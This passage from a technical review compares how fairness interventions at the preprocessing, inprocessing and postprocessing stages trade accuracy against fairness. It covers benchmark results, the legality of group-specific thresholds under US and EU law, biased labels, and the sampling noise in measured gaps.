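The most important difference is probably that Islam and colleagues used hard decisions. Their version of the equalized-odds method receives only the model's yes-or-no decision and the person's group, and the optimality theorem doesn't cover that version unless the decisions contain everything useful in the scores. Their results for Adult fit this explanation. Methods that target error rates generally lost less accuracy than methods for demographic parity, and the two postprocessing methods that broke this pattern, equalized-odds flipping and calibrated equalized odds, both change decisions at random.

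Unequal tolerances could also explain a difference of this size. In the bank example, exact equality loses 3.4 points more than a tolerance of 0.10 does. On Adult, logistic regression already did well on equalized odds with no fairness method. A developer who could accept a small gap in error rates between groups might therefore have changed few decisions, whereas exact equality required removing the gap entirely.

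However, a looser tolerance did not help every competing method much. When Islam and colleagues tightened the method by Celis and others from its 80% limit to full equality, accuracy changed by no more than 1%. The method targeted a different fairness measure, so this result provides little evidence about equalized odds, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole conflict to tolerances.

The base models in the 2022 study were fairly well matched, because many of the inprocessing methods were themselves linear models and so did not start with a large advantage over logistic regression. But using logistic regression could still have worsened the results of postprocessing. A linear model can miss patterns that gradient boosting finds, and its scores are then further from Bayes optimal, which weakens the theorem's guarantee.

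Small datasets add noise to both the thresholds and the measured gaps. Woodworth and colleagues calculated how many people are enough to tell a perfectly fair model from one with a violation of at least α, with a probability of error of at most δ:

n > 16 ln(32/δ) / (α² × P)

P is the share of people in the smallest combination of group and outcome. For the bank, that combination is qualified members of group B, who make up 10% of applicants. With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a sample size of about 103,000 people. This is a cautious bound, and a smaller sample would often be enough, but the German credit data contain only 1,000 people.

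Islam and colleagues cited Woodworth and colleagues in support of their ranking, but the two examples in that paper are only indirectly related to limited data. Postprocessing fails in the example with hard decisions even when data are unlimited, and it fails in the other because the model is too restricted. Limited data matter because developers must restrict their models when they have less data.

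The two findings are compatible. Randomly changing the hard decisions of a logistic regression can lose more accuracy than intervening at other stages, while setting thresholds on the best available scores does not. The 2022 result is a good reason to be cautious about the software many developers were using, but it doesn't show that intervening after training is inherently worse.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

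No full replication of the study seems to have appeared, but later work tests parts of its argument. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) is the most practical challenge. Narla applied group thresholds to 21 combinations of model and dataset, in areas such as criminal justice, lending, health and education. Thresholds set for equalized odds narrowed the gap in 15 combinations and widened it in the other six.

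Thresholds set for demographic parity also failed in several cases. They narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations where it had been above 0.2. When the gap had been below 0.05, they widened it in three cases out of four. In agricultural lending, for example, a gap of 0.009 grew to 0.031.

Five failures had large initial gaps, and Narla traced four of them to tiny groups. The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single decision could move a group's acceptance rate from 0 to 1. After Narla dropped groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, the thresholds narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 combinations.

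The remaining failure was a random forest that predicted students' grades. Narla had set the thresholds on the training records, which the forest had memorized with 100% accuracy. Its scores on those records were a poor guide to its scores on new students, and the gap grew from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla set the thresholds on records held out from training, the gap fell to 0.007. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a fairness toolkit, recommends enforcing fairness on validation data for this reason.

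Cruz and Hardt avoided both problems by keeping only the largest racial groups and setting thresholds on a validation set. Narla's results therefore limit how developers should use postprocessing more than they contradict its ranking, and Narla did not test methods from the other stages. The results do raise the possibility that some of postprocessing's advantage in Cruz and Hardt's comparison came from using fresh records, because exponentiated gradient enforces its constraint on the training data. With more than half a million people in each census task, the benefit of fresh records was probably small.

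In *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked whether an inprocessing method would still work if applied after training. They first trained a model for accuracy alone. They then trained a second model, the adjuster, to correct the first model's predictions so that an adversary would find it harder to guess each person's group from them, while changing the predictions as little as possible.

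On Adult, COMPAS and German credit, this gave a balance of accuracy and fairness similar to that of ordinary adversarial training. Eberhard and colleagues also proved that the two approaches give identical results for ordinary linear regression if the fairness penalty is convex and no feature is an exact combination of the others. These results indirectly support Cruz and Hardt, because they suggest that the same correction can work equally well during or after training. But the adjuster can use all of a person's features, so its success is not evidence for or against simple group thresholds.

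Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) found in *Where to Intervene?* that postprocessing tended to give the most stable trade-offs when models learned from noisier data, in this case synthetic records designed to protect privacy.

### Limits of the result

Cruz and Hardt tested only one fairness measure, equalized odds, and one sensitive attribute, race. The theorem suggests that thresholds also work well for demographic parity, but they didn't test this. They also evaluated only hard decisions, so their results don't cover cases where, for example, a loan officer sees the score itself.

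The study used only tables with a modest number of meaningful columns, where gradient boosting is very strong, and no images or text. It compared group thresholds with five methods that had usable public code, so it did not test reweighing, the disparate impact remover or adversarial training. A new inprocessing method could still beat group thresholds, particularly on a small dataset or with a base model that has to be simple.

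The most serious practical limit is that the thresholds depend on each person's group. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) lists earlier postprocessing methods, all but a few of which need the sensitive attribute at the time of the decision. A bank may not have that information, or the law may forbid it from holding applicants of different races to different standards. Such a bank could still use an inprocessing method that needs the attribute only during training. The study's ranking doesn't settle which method the bank should choose, because it couldn't use the top-ranked one.

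## Does the answer change with the fairness measure, the groups and the type of output?

Cruz and Hardt's ranking applies to equalized odds, racial groups and hard decisions. Defrance and colleagues varied all three in ABCFair, their 2024 benchmark. In their main results, group thresholds came first when the output was a hard decision but fell far behind when it was a score. Changing the fairness measure or the group definitions affected the ranking less.

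### Ten methods on the same network

ABCFair attaches every method to the same neural network. Defrance and colleagues chose the network's size and training settings based on how well it performed without a fairness method. They then ran each method at 7 to 11 strengths and averaged the results over five random splits.

The four preprocessing methods repair features, flip labels, resample groups or learn new representations. Of the five inprocessing methods, the prejudice remover and two methods from the fairret package add a fairness penalty to the training objective, and LAFTR adds an adversary. The fifth is exponentiated gradient. The only postprocessing method is group thresholds, run with Cruz and Hardt's software.

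The benchmark covers seven fairness measures and three ways of defining groups:

- Binary: two groups, such as men and women.
- Parallel: several attributes, each checked separately, so that the test compares men with women and then one race with another.
- Intersectional: every combination of attributes, such as older Black women.

The detailed results come from the census task on public health insurance that Cruz and Hardt also used, with sex, age and race as the sensitive attributes.

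ABCFair measures a violation by dividing each group's rate by the rate for everyone and taking the largest distance from 1. The bank in the earlier examples accepts 50% of group A, 20% of group B and 35% of all applicants. Group B's ratio is 0.20 / 0.35 = 0.57, so the violation is 0.43, while the difference between the groups is 0.30. If the bank accepted only 5% and 2%, the difference would fall to 0.03 but the violation would still be 0.43. A limit of 0.01 in ABCFair is therefore not the same requirement as a tolerance of 0.01 in Cruz and Hardt's study.

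### Hard decisions against scores

For each limit on the violation, Defrance and colleagues report the best result among the strengths that met it. The table shows their results for demographic parity with two groups. A dash means no strength they tried met the limit. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Stage | Accuracy, limit 0.01 | Accuracy, limit 0.05 | AUROC, limit 0.01 | AUROC, limit 0.05 |
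|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature repair | Preprocessing | – | – | – | 81.2 |
| Label flipping | Preprocessing | – | 78.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| Resampling | Preprocessing | – | 78.8 | – | 81.3 |
| Learned fair representations | Preprocessing | – | – | – | 63.0 |
| Fairret, norm penalty | Inprocessing | – | 78.8 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| Fairret, projection penalty | Inprocessing | – | 78.5 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| Prejudice remover | Inprocessing | – | 78.9 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
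| LAFTR | Inprocessing | – | – | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Exponentiated gradient | Inprocessing | 49.6 | 72.3 | 70.5 | 71.1 |
| Group thresholds | Postprocessing | 78.8 | 78.8 | 69.5 | 69.6 |

The unconstrained network had an accuracy of 78.8% and a violation of 0.11 on hard decisions. Group thresholds reduced the violation to 0.01 or less without measurable loss of accuracy. Exponentiated gradient was the only other method to meet that limit, but its accuracy was about 50%.

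That is weak evidence against exponentiated gradient in general. Even at a limit of 0.10, which the unconstrained network almost met, the method's accuracy was only 72.3%. Most of the other methods lost no accuracy at that limit, so the low accuracy probably comes from how exponentiated gradient worked with this network rather than from the fairness constraint. It did much better with gradient boosting in Cruz and Hardt's study.

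For scores, ABCFair measures performance by AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here someone with public insurance, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 50% corresponds to random guessing and 100% to a perfect ranking.

A method that outputs only yes or no creates a great many ties. The bank accepts 74.3% of its qualified applicants and 13.8% of the unqualified ones. If it treats those decisions as scores of 1 and 0, the AUROC is:

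(1 + TPR − FPR) / 2 = (1 + 0.743 − 0.138) / 2 = 0.80

The original scores would normally do better, because they also rank people within the accepted and refused groups.

Losing that ranking accounts for nearly all of the drop in AUROC with group thresholds. The unconstrained network's scores had an AUROC of 81.2% and a violation of 0.046, so they already met the limit of 0.05. Applying group thresholds at that limit still reduced the AUROC to 69.6%, and tightening the limit to 0.01 reduced it by only another 0.1 points.

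The loss matters if a loan officer sees the output before deciding, or if the bank uses it to set interest rates. Defrance and colleagues point out that human review is especially likely where decisions greatly affect someone's life. The bank could show the officer the original scores, but they would still contain the original gap. Postprocessing could also adjust the scores, for example by adding a constant to everyone's score in one group, which would keep the ranking within each group. ABCFair included no such method, so its results on scores apply to group thresholds, not postprocessing as a whole.

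Fair scores do not guarantee fair decisions. ABCFair checks demographic parity on scores by comparing each group's average. Suppose four people in group A score 0.35, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.55, and four in group B score 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.65. Both averages are 0.50, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts three people from A and one from B. This is how the three penalty methods could meet the limit of 0.01 on scores but miss it on hard decisions. ABCFair obtained those decisions by applying a threshold of 0.5 to everyone's scores.

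### Why preprocessing misses strict limits

None of the four preprocessing methods met the 0.01 limit on hard decisions, and only label flipping met it on scores. Even when Defrance and colleagues ran feature repair at up to five times its standard maximum strength, the violation on hard decisions stayed above 0.05.

As with reweighing, a model trained on altered data can still accept the groups at different rates, and preprocessing has no later step to correct the gap.

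Label flipping's success on scores fits this account. A well-fitted model's average score in a group tends to be close to the group's average training label. Equalizing average labels across groups therefore roughly equalizes average scores, but it does not control how many people in each group score above 0.5.

### Changing the fairness measure

The results on scores barely changed when equal opportunity replaced demographic parity. At the strictest limits for intersectional groups, the projection penalty came first under both measures, followed by the norm penalty and the prejudice remover. Group thresholds had an AUROC of 68.0% under demographic parity and 68.3% under equal opportunity. The type of output affected the ranking of methods on this task far more than the choice between these two measures did.

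Defrance and colleagues conclude that preprocessing improves one specific fairness measure, whereas inprocessing improves all of them. The prejudice remover, an inprocessing method, supports this because it targets only demographic parity yet met every equal opportunity limit. But two preprocessing methods, label flipping and resampling, also met the strictest equal opportunity limit for two groups without targeting that measure. The pattern appears only with more detailed groups and on a single task, so it may not hold elsewhere.

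Fewer methods can target other fairness measures. For example, only two of the ten methods, the fairret penalties, can target predictive parity, which requires that the same share of accepted applicants repay in each group.

It can also conflict with the measures the bank already uses. Narla cites a 2017 proof by Chouldechova that several fairness measures cannot all hold when groups have different base rates, except under narrow conditions. In the bank's case, 80% of the people it accepts from group A are qualified, compared with 60% in group B. If the bank achieved equalized odds by raising group B's true and false positive rates to match group A's, it would accept 16 qualified and 16 unqualified people from B. Only 50% of those accepted from B would then be qualified, so the gap in predictive parity would grow from 0.20 to 0.30. The changes that make a method rank first on equalized odds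 could therefore make it rank badly on predictive parity.

### Dividing people into smaller groups

The same model looks less fair when groups are defined in more detail. Measured on scores, the unconstrained network's demographic parity violation was 0.046 with two groups, 0.17 with attributes considered in parallel, and 0.48 with their intersections.

The violation increases from parallel to intersectional groups because the rate for all women is an average of the rates for Black women, white women and others, so it cannot be further from the overall rate than the most extreme of them. Suppose equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men apply for a loan, and the lender accepts 10%, 50%, 50% and 10% of them respectively. Women and men both have an acceptance rate of 30%, as do Black and white applicants, so the parallel violation is zero. The intersectional violation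 is 0.67, because Black women and white men are accepted at a third of the overall rate.

Small groups also add noise, and a measure that takes the largest violation is most affected by the noisiest group. To limit this noise, Defrance and colleagues merged the smaller racial categories and divided age into only two bands.

The same method was best for hard decisions when the groups were smaller. The strictest limit for intersectional groups was 0.50, which still allows one group's rate to be half the overall rate. Only group thresholds and exponentiated gradient met it, with accuracies of 78.3% and 72.3%. At a parallel limit of 0.10, group thresholds had an accuracy of 77.5%, a loss of just over one percentage point.

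Adding groups can make computation slow, depending on the software. *OxonFair* searches combinations of thresholds, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of groups. On Adult, the search took 0.04 seconds for two racial groups, 0.79 seconds for four and 43 seconds for five. Cruz and Hardt's linear program avoids searching every combination.

### What each stage needs

A bank can use only the methods that its data and contracts allow. Every method in the table below needs the sensitive attribute for the records used to fit it, but only some need it for each new applicant.

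| Approach | Training data | Control over training | Group of each new applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing, resampling or label changes | All | Must retrain the model | Not needed |
| Feature repair by group | All | Must retrain the model | Needed |
| Penalty, adversary or exponentiated gradient | All | Must change or repeat training | Not needed |
| Group thresholds | A sample with scores and groups, plus outcomes for equal opportunity or equalized odds | None | Needed |

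Postprocessing may be the only option for a bank that buys its model. Narla notes that a vendor may retrain on its own schedule, or provide predictions through an interface without revealing how it built the model. Defrance and colleagues describe the reverse problem for organizations that publish data, which can repair the data but cannot guarantee that models other people train on it will be fair.

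Group thresholds require knowing every applicant's group, which Defrance and colleagues consider often infeasible in practice. Using that information may also be illegal.

### When the law may forbid group thresholds

US employment law has the clearest prohibition. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (U.S. Code § 2000e–2) has made it unlawful for employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or to "use different cutoff scores for" them, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring model's score counts as such a test, an employer cannot lawfully set different thresholds for these groups or add a constant to one group's scores.

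The same section also makes employers liable for some neutral practices that have unequal effects, known as disparate impact. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe how courts generally handle these cases:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice leads to different outcomes for different groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
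3. The plaintiff shows that the employer could have met the same need with a less discriminatory alternative.

Cen and colleagues treat the last step as a question about the Pareto frontier. If the employer's model is far from the frontier, fairer models with similar performance exist. But a frontier drawn using different cut-offs for different groups would be a poor guide, because it could consist of models the employer is not allowed to use. The relevant comparison is among methods that apply the same cut-off to every group.

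The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) similarly forbids creditors to consider race, color, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction", unless another law permits or requires it. That wording could cover using the attribute in training as well as when making the decision. The current version of the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* still bars creditors from using information to discriminate on a prohibited basis.

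US regulators have meanwhile reduced the pressure on lenders to close gaps. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalized a rule to stop using disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*). In October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). A victory for them would not in itself make group thresholds lawful, because a separate rule bans considering race.

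*Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) uses loan cut-offs that vary by group as its main illustration of algorithmic fairness, and argues that US law is likely to treat most such methods as affirmative action. Courts that object to any classification by race do so whether it is meant to help or harm the group.

EU law leaves slightly more room. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) compares group thresholds to hiring quotas, on which the EU's Court of Justice has been strict. In *Kalanke*, the court rejected a policy that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. In *Marschall*, it accepted a similar policy because an individual man's circumstances could still change the decision in his favor. In *Abrahamsson*, it struck down a policy that allowed a university to hire a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

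Weerts and colleagues infer that a group threshold could be lawful as a tie-breaker. An employer might treat candidates whose scores differ by no more than 0.05 as equally qualified, then prefer those from the underrepresented group, much as reject option classification does. Someone would have to review individual circumstances, so a fully automatic version would probably not be lawful. It is also unclear whether a court would accept scores of 0.90 and 0.92 as equal qualifications.

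They mainly argue, however, that many fairness interventions are not positive action. If the training labels reflect past prejudice, or the model is less accurate for one group, correcting this prevents discrimination without giving anyone a preference. They cite the dating app Breeze, which asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm so that it recommended dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute found that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act. The argument is strongest when independent evidence shows bias in the labels or the model, since a gap between groups does not by itself show what caused it.

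### Working without the attribute

Weerts and colleagues cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim's view that a model may pass legal scrutiny in the United States if it uses the protected attribute only during training. For example, a developer might give a minority group more weight in training to improve predictions for that group, possibly without worsening them for anyone else.

Intervening earlier is not a complete legal defense. Weerts and colleagues argue that any method that enforces demographic parity or equalized odds when base rates differ creates a hidden quota, regardless of the stage at which it is applied. Wilms and Heitz observed that inprocessing can also reproduce group thresholds through proxies. The legal advantage of intervening earlier may therefore depend on whether a court looks at the model's inputs or its effects.

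Europe's new data rules also suit the earlier stages better. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the AI Act in July 2026. The new Article 4a, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that providers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. A developer can delete it after training a model, but applying group thresholds requires the sensitive attribute again for every applicant.

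A bank that simply lacks the attribute can try to infer it. *OxonFair* trains a second classifier to guess each person's group and sets a threshold for each guessed group. It chooses the thresholds using records where the true groups are known, so that the gap between the true groups closes even though some guesses are wrong. On COMPAS, with race removed from the model's inputs, this method matched or beat those in existing toolkits on equal opportunity.

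In a test on Twitter posts, using people's true gender did not reliably work better than guessing it. The gap in true positive rates was 21.4 percentage points without a fairness method. When the software maximized accuracy, the gap fell to 8.5 points with guessed gender and 6.0 with true gender. When it maximized the F1 score, the gap fell to 2.1 points with guessed gender and 5.6 with true gender. The Oxford researchers who built the toolkit think that a shortage of positive examples limited the results more than wrong guesses about gender did.

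Inferring race solves the problem of missing data but probably not the legal problem, because a threshold based on someone's apparent race still treats people differently by race. The researchers describe their method as a form of positive discrimination and warn that it may be inappropriate for legal or ethical reasons.

In ABCFair, the fairret penalties and the prejudice remover look most promising for a bank that cannot use the sensitive attribute in decisions. With two groups and a limit of 0.05, their accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of that of group thresholds. But ABCFair users can choose whether the network receives the sensitive attribute as an input, and the published tables do not compare the two settings, so they do not show how much accuracy the bank would lose by leaving it out.

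## Is the loss of accuracy real when the labels are biased?

In the comparisons so far, accuracy means agreement with recorded outcomes. If the records are systematically wrong about one group, a model can lose measured accuracy by making better decisions about that group.

In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways data can be biased. Label bias means that the recorded outcomes contain errors that differ by group. Their example is a US healthcare algorithm that used patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Less money had historically been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score. Selection bias means that the people in the data do not represent the population. For example, the Dutch tax authority's data on benefit fraud relied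 heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been quicker to report foreigners.

### When a better decision counts as an error

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants in group A and 100 in group B, and the two groups have identical finances. In each group, 50 people have a high income, and 40 of them would repay. The other 50 have a low income, and 10 of them would repay. The most accurate rule is to accept only people with a high income, which is correct for 80% of applicants.

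Now suppose the bank wrongly recorded half of group B's good borrowers as defaulters, regardless of their income. According to the records, only 20 of the 50 high-income applicants in B repaid. An unconstrained model that knows each person's group would give these high-income applicants a score of 0.4 and refuse everyone in B. Under demographic parity, the bank would accept the highest-scoring half of B, which restores the best rule.

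| | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | 0.775 | 0.65 |
| Model with equal acceptance rates | 0.725 | 0.80 |

The correction lowers accuracy by five percentage points when measured against the biased records, but raises it by fifteen when measured against actual repayment. This assumes that the two groups repay equally often. If the records were correct and people in group B did repay less often, the five-point loss would be real.

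### Simulations with known errors

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested whether the loss of accuracy is real on synthetic data, where they knew the true labels and could control how many of the observed labels were wrong. The true labels were unrelated to group membership. They compared an unconstrained classifier with three methods that aimed at demographic parity: reweighing, a fairness penalty, and a version of the penalty that also used unlabeled data.

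Wick and colleagues scored the same models on both the biased labels and the true labels. The fairer models sometimes did worse on the biased labels, as in most published comparisons, but they did better on the true labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of label bias.

The simulation assumes that the truth satisfies demographic parity and then rewards models that do, which may seem circular. But satisfying demographic parity doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that accepts people at random also satisfies it. Wick and colleagues also tested a case where the assumption was false. They treated the COMPAS labels, which have different base rates by race, as the truth and added biased errors to them. Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy on the original labels when the added bias was small, and improved it only when the bias was large enough.

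The 2019 NeurIPS review of *Unlocking Fairness* praised the ideas but found the experimental validation lacking. The paper's simulations show that the loss of accuracy can be illusory, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Why selection bias is different

Wick and colleagues introduced selection bias by removing some of the disadvantaged group's positive examples from the training data, while keeping label bias at 20%. The unconstrained model became unfair to that group. Reweighing and the ordinary penalty overcorrected, making the model unfair to the other group and lowering accuracy on both the biased and the true labels.

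The bank example shows how this can happen. The table gives the results of applying the best rule, which accepts everyone with a high income, to three versions of group B's records.

| Group B's records | Acceptance rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and identical to group A's | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Half of the good borrowers recorded as defaulters | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
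| Half of the good borrowers missing | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Mislabeling people doesn't change the acceptance rate, because they are still in the data, but omitting people does. Good borrowers tend to have high incomes, so if half of group B's good borrowers are missing, the group looks poorer than it is, and the best rule seems to favor group A. If the bank closes this false gap by accepting some low-income applicants from B, it will accept about 58% of B's real applicants and 50% of A's, and its accuracy on B will fall from 0.80 to 0.75.

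Favier and colleagues proved a general version of this for average scores. Suppose the true outcomes satisfy demographic parity, and selection bias works against one group but not the other. The correct model will then show a gap between the groups' average scores on the biased data, however large the dataset, unless the features carry no information about the outcome. A method that drives this gap to zero therefore moves away from the correct model.

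The third fairness method that Wick and colleagues tested avoided the problem by measuring the gap on an unlabeled sample free of selection bias. Its acceptance rates stayed almost equal across groups. A bank could similarly measure acceptance rates among all its applicants, not just past borrowers whose outcomes it knows. Group thresholds for demographic parity could use the same data because setting them doesn't require known outcomes, but the study did not test postprocessing.

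### Does the type of bias favor a stage?

Favier and colleagues argue that preprocessing has an advantage under selection bias, because inprocessing and postprocessing methods that equalize a model's outputs will correct for a gap that isn't real. Reweighing can reverse one form of selection bias. If half of B's good borrowers were missing from the data, reweighing would bring a high-income applicant's odds of repaying to three to one in both groups, close to the true odds of four to one.

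Experiments have not confirmed this advantage. Reweighing overcorrected in simulations by Wick and colleagues. In simulations by Favier and colleagues, it did worse than expected under selection bias. They could not fully explain this result, but suspect that their base model, a random forest, responds weakly to weights. In the same tests, adversarial training performed best overall under label bias but struggled with selection bias. Legast, Fouss and Calders injected both kinds of bias into real datasets with little discrimination and found that other characteristics of a dataset also affect which methods work.

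Postprocessing also has a theoretical argument in its favor. If errors or omissions depend only on a person's group and true outcome, correcting the scores for them does not change how people rank within their group. Favier and colleagues point out that the correction amounts to choosing a different threshold for each group. In the example with wrong labels, any threshold between 0.1 and 0.4 for group B would restore the best rule.

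The right threshold is hard to choose because many different amounts of bias could have produced the same records. If the label errors also depend on other features, such as occupation, the order within a group may be wrong, and changing the threshold cannot correct it.

The data can sometimes rule out label bias as the only explanation for a gap between groups. In a small example by Favier and colleagues, every man with a doctorate has the favorable label and no man with only a bachelor's degree does. Random errors in the men's labels would have created exceptions to this pattern, so the men's true rate must be close to the recorded 71%. Similar reasoning puts the women's true rate between 27% and 41%, so label bias cannot explain the whole gap. With real data, this test requires very accurate estimates of each person's probability of having the favorable label.

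### Equalized odds and the sandbox study

Equalized odds has the opposite weakness to demographic parity. In the table of group B's records, missing borrowers leave both error rates unchanged, while wrong labels double the false positive rate. If the bank enforced equalized odds on the wrong labels, the most accurate solution as measured by those labels would accept 40% of group A's defaulters instead of 20%. That would lower true accuracy on group A from 0.80 to 0.70 without helping group B.

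*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) tests equalized odds under several kinds of bias. It starts from Blum and Stangl's theorem that enforcing equalized odds on data with missing positive examples can recover the best classifier under certain conditions, including equal base rates across groups.

The researchers simulated people with three features, put 20% of them in a minority group, and deleted varying shares of the minority's positive examples. They then compared grid search, an inprocessing method, with group thresholds. They measured how often the resulting model made the same decision as the best classifier on unbiased test data.

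On average, the inprocessing method matched the best classifier in 84% of cases with 300 training examples, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. Even with 3,000 examples, the unconstrained model was closer to the best classifier if no more than 20% of the minority's positive examples were missing. Postprocessing gave very similar results.

These data requirements may be unusually high because Akpinar and colleagues also flipped 40% of all labels at random. Still, the model had only seven parameters, and more complex models usually need more data.

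Both methods did much worse when the theorem's conditions did not hold. With base rates of 80% in the majority and 50% in the minority, the inprocessing method matched the best classifier for only 42% of minority members, less than the 50% expected from random guessing. Neither method could recover the best classifier when label errors were more common in one group, because that classifier violates equalized odds on such data.

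Inprocessing performed best when base rates differed or when one feature was often missing for the minority. Akpinar and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it could leave part of the gap open. They had set it to weigh fairness and accuracy equally, whereas postprocessing had to equalize the error rates exactly. Cruz and Hardt criticized earlier comparisons for the same mismatch, so this result is weak evidence about the stages themselves. When the data are misleading, a looser tolerance can help simply because it limits how much a method adjusts for a false gap.

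### A real dataset with two sets of labels

Simulated data probably miss much of the noise and complexity of real decisions. Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, therefore created a dataset with two labels for each student, the actual exam result and a human guess. They took real records of high-school students' study habits, leisure activities and exam results, and asked people to guess how well the students had done from the other information. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, reports that these guesses were biased against boys.

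Defrance and colleagues included the 856-student dataset in their ABCFair benchmark. They trained models on the human guesses, then scored the models' predictions against both the guesses and the actual results. The sensitive attributes were sex and parents' education, and the fairness measure was demographic parity.

Models lost accuracy as they became fairer when scored on people's biased guesses, but gained accuracy when scored on the actual results. Defrance and colleagues also found that methods with a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the guesses did worse on the actual results. A likely reason is that a method can match biased guesses closely by reproducing the guessers' prejudices. Lenders concludes more cautiously from her own tests that methods with a good trade-off on biased labels do not *necessarily* do well on fair ones.

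The experiment is small. If a third of the students were in the test set, the standard error of an accuracy of 0.8 would be about 2.4 percentage points. Comparisons between methods are more precise because they use the same students, and Defrance and colleagues averaged over five splits, but small differences could still be noise. The experiment also covers only one task, and the bias in its labels comes from participants guessing about strangers. Errors in a bank's records might follow a different pattern.

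The actual exam results may be biased too, as Defrance and colleagues acknowledge. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) notes that discrimination can lead students with the same potential to get different grades, so accurate predictions of exam results may still be unfair to students. The dataset still shows what happens when a less biased label replaces a more biased one, which most benchmarks cannot show.

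The experiment doesn't overturn Cruz and Hardt's ranking of the stages, because its main result concerns the reversal of the trade-off, not which stage is best. Defrance and colleagues also consider Cruz and Hardt's census tasks free of label bias. The reversal is a more serious concern for datasets such as COMPAS, where the labels omit undetected crimes.

### Small losses on recorded labels

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) found in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* that improving fairness barely reduced accuracy, even when they measured accuracy on recorded outcomes. Their result therefore doesn't depend on the labels being wrong.

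They studied four programs that could help only a limited number of cases:

- mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for students at risk of dropping out of school in El Salvador
- advice for classroom projects at risk of missing their target on the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose.

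The first three were projects with government agencies, and the fourth used public data. In all four, the researchers set group thresholds to equalize true positive rates while keeping the total number selected the same. They chose the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on a later period. They measured accuracy as precision, the share of selected cases that had the predicted outcome.

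The unadjusted models had large disparities. In the jail program, the true positive rate was about 50% higher for white people than for others. Setting a separate threshold for each group greatly reduced the disparities in all four programs, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity helps explain why adjusting thresholds by group loses so little precision. A program that can help only 500 people selects those with the highest scores, and many people just below the cut-off also need help. Replacing someone just above one group's threshold with someone just below another's therefore changes precision very little. For example, replacing ten people who each have a 55% chance of needing help with ten who have a 50% chance loses half a correct selection on average. A lender that accepts most applicants may have to move its thresholds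 further and so lose more precision. The loss could also be larger if the features predict outcomes much less accurately for one group.

The study mainly compared group thresholds with no correction, so it doesn't rank preprocessing, inprocessing and postprocessing. Its labels could also be biased, since a jail booking, for instance, depends on policing as well as on a person's behavior. The thresholds equalized the groups' chances of selection among people the police later booked, but may not have done so among everyone who needed mental health care.

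## How much of a ranking comes from random seeds and tuning?

Fairness methods often differ by only a few percentage points, and a measured gap between groups can change that much by chance. The gap depends partly on which people end up in the test data. For a neural network, it also depends on the random seed used in training, which sets the starting weights and the order in which the network processes the data. Tuning can also change the ranking, since a method may do well with some settings and badly with others.

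### Why gaps vary more than accuracy

Accuracy uses everyone in the test data, whereas a true positive rate uses only the qualified members of one group. If n qualified people have a true positive rate of p, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 0.80:

| Qualified people in the group | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.057 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
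| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.79 to 0.81 |

The gap between two groups includes sampling error from both, and with 50 qualified people in each group its standard error is 0.08. A fairness violation is the absolute value of the gap, so chance errors don't cancel out when averaged. Across repeated test samples of this size, a perfectly fair model would show an average gap of about 0.06.

The bank in the earlier examples has 50 qualified applicants in group A and 20 in group B. The gap in true positive rates between the groups is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.12, so the 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.44 and includes zero. The bank's accuracy of 0.82 has a standard error of only 0.03.

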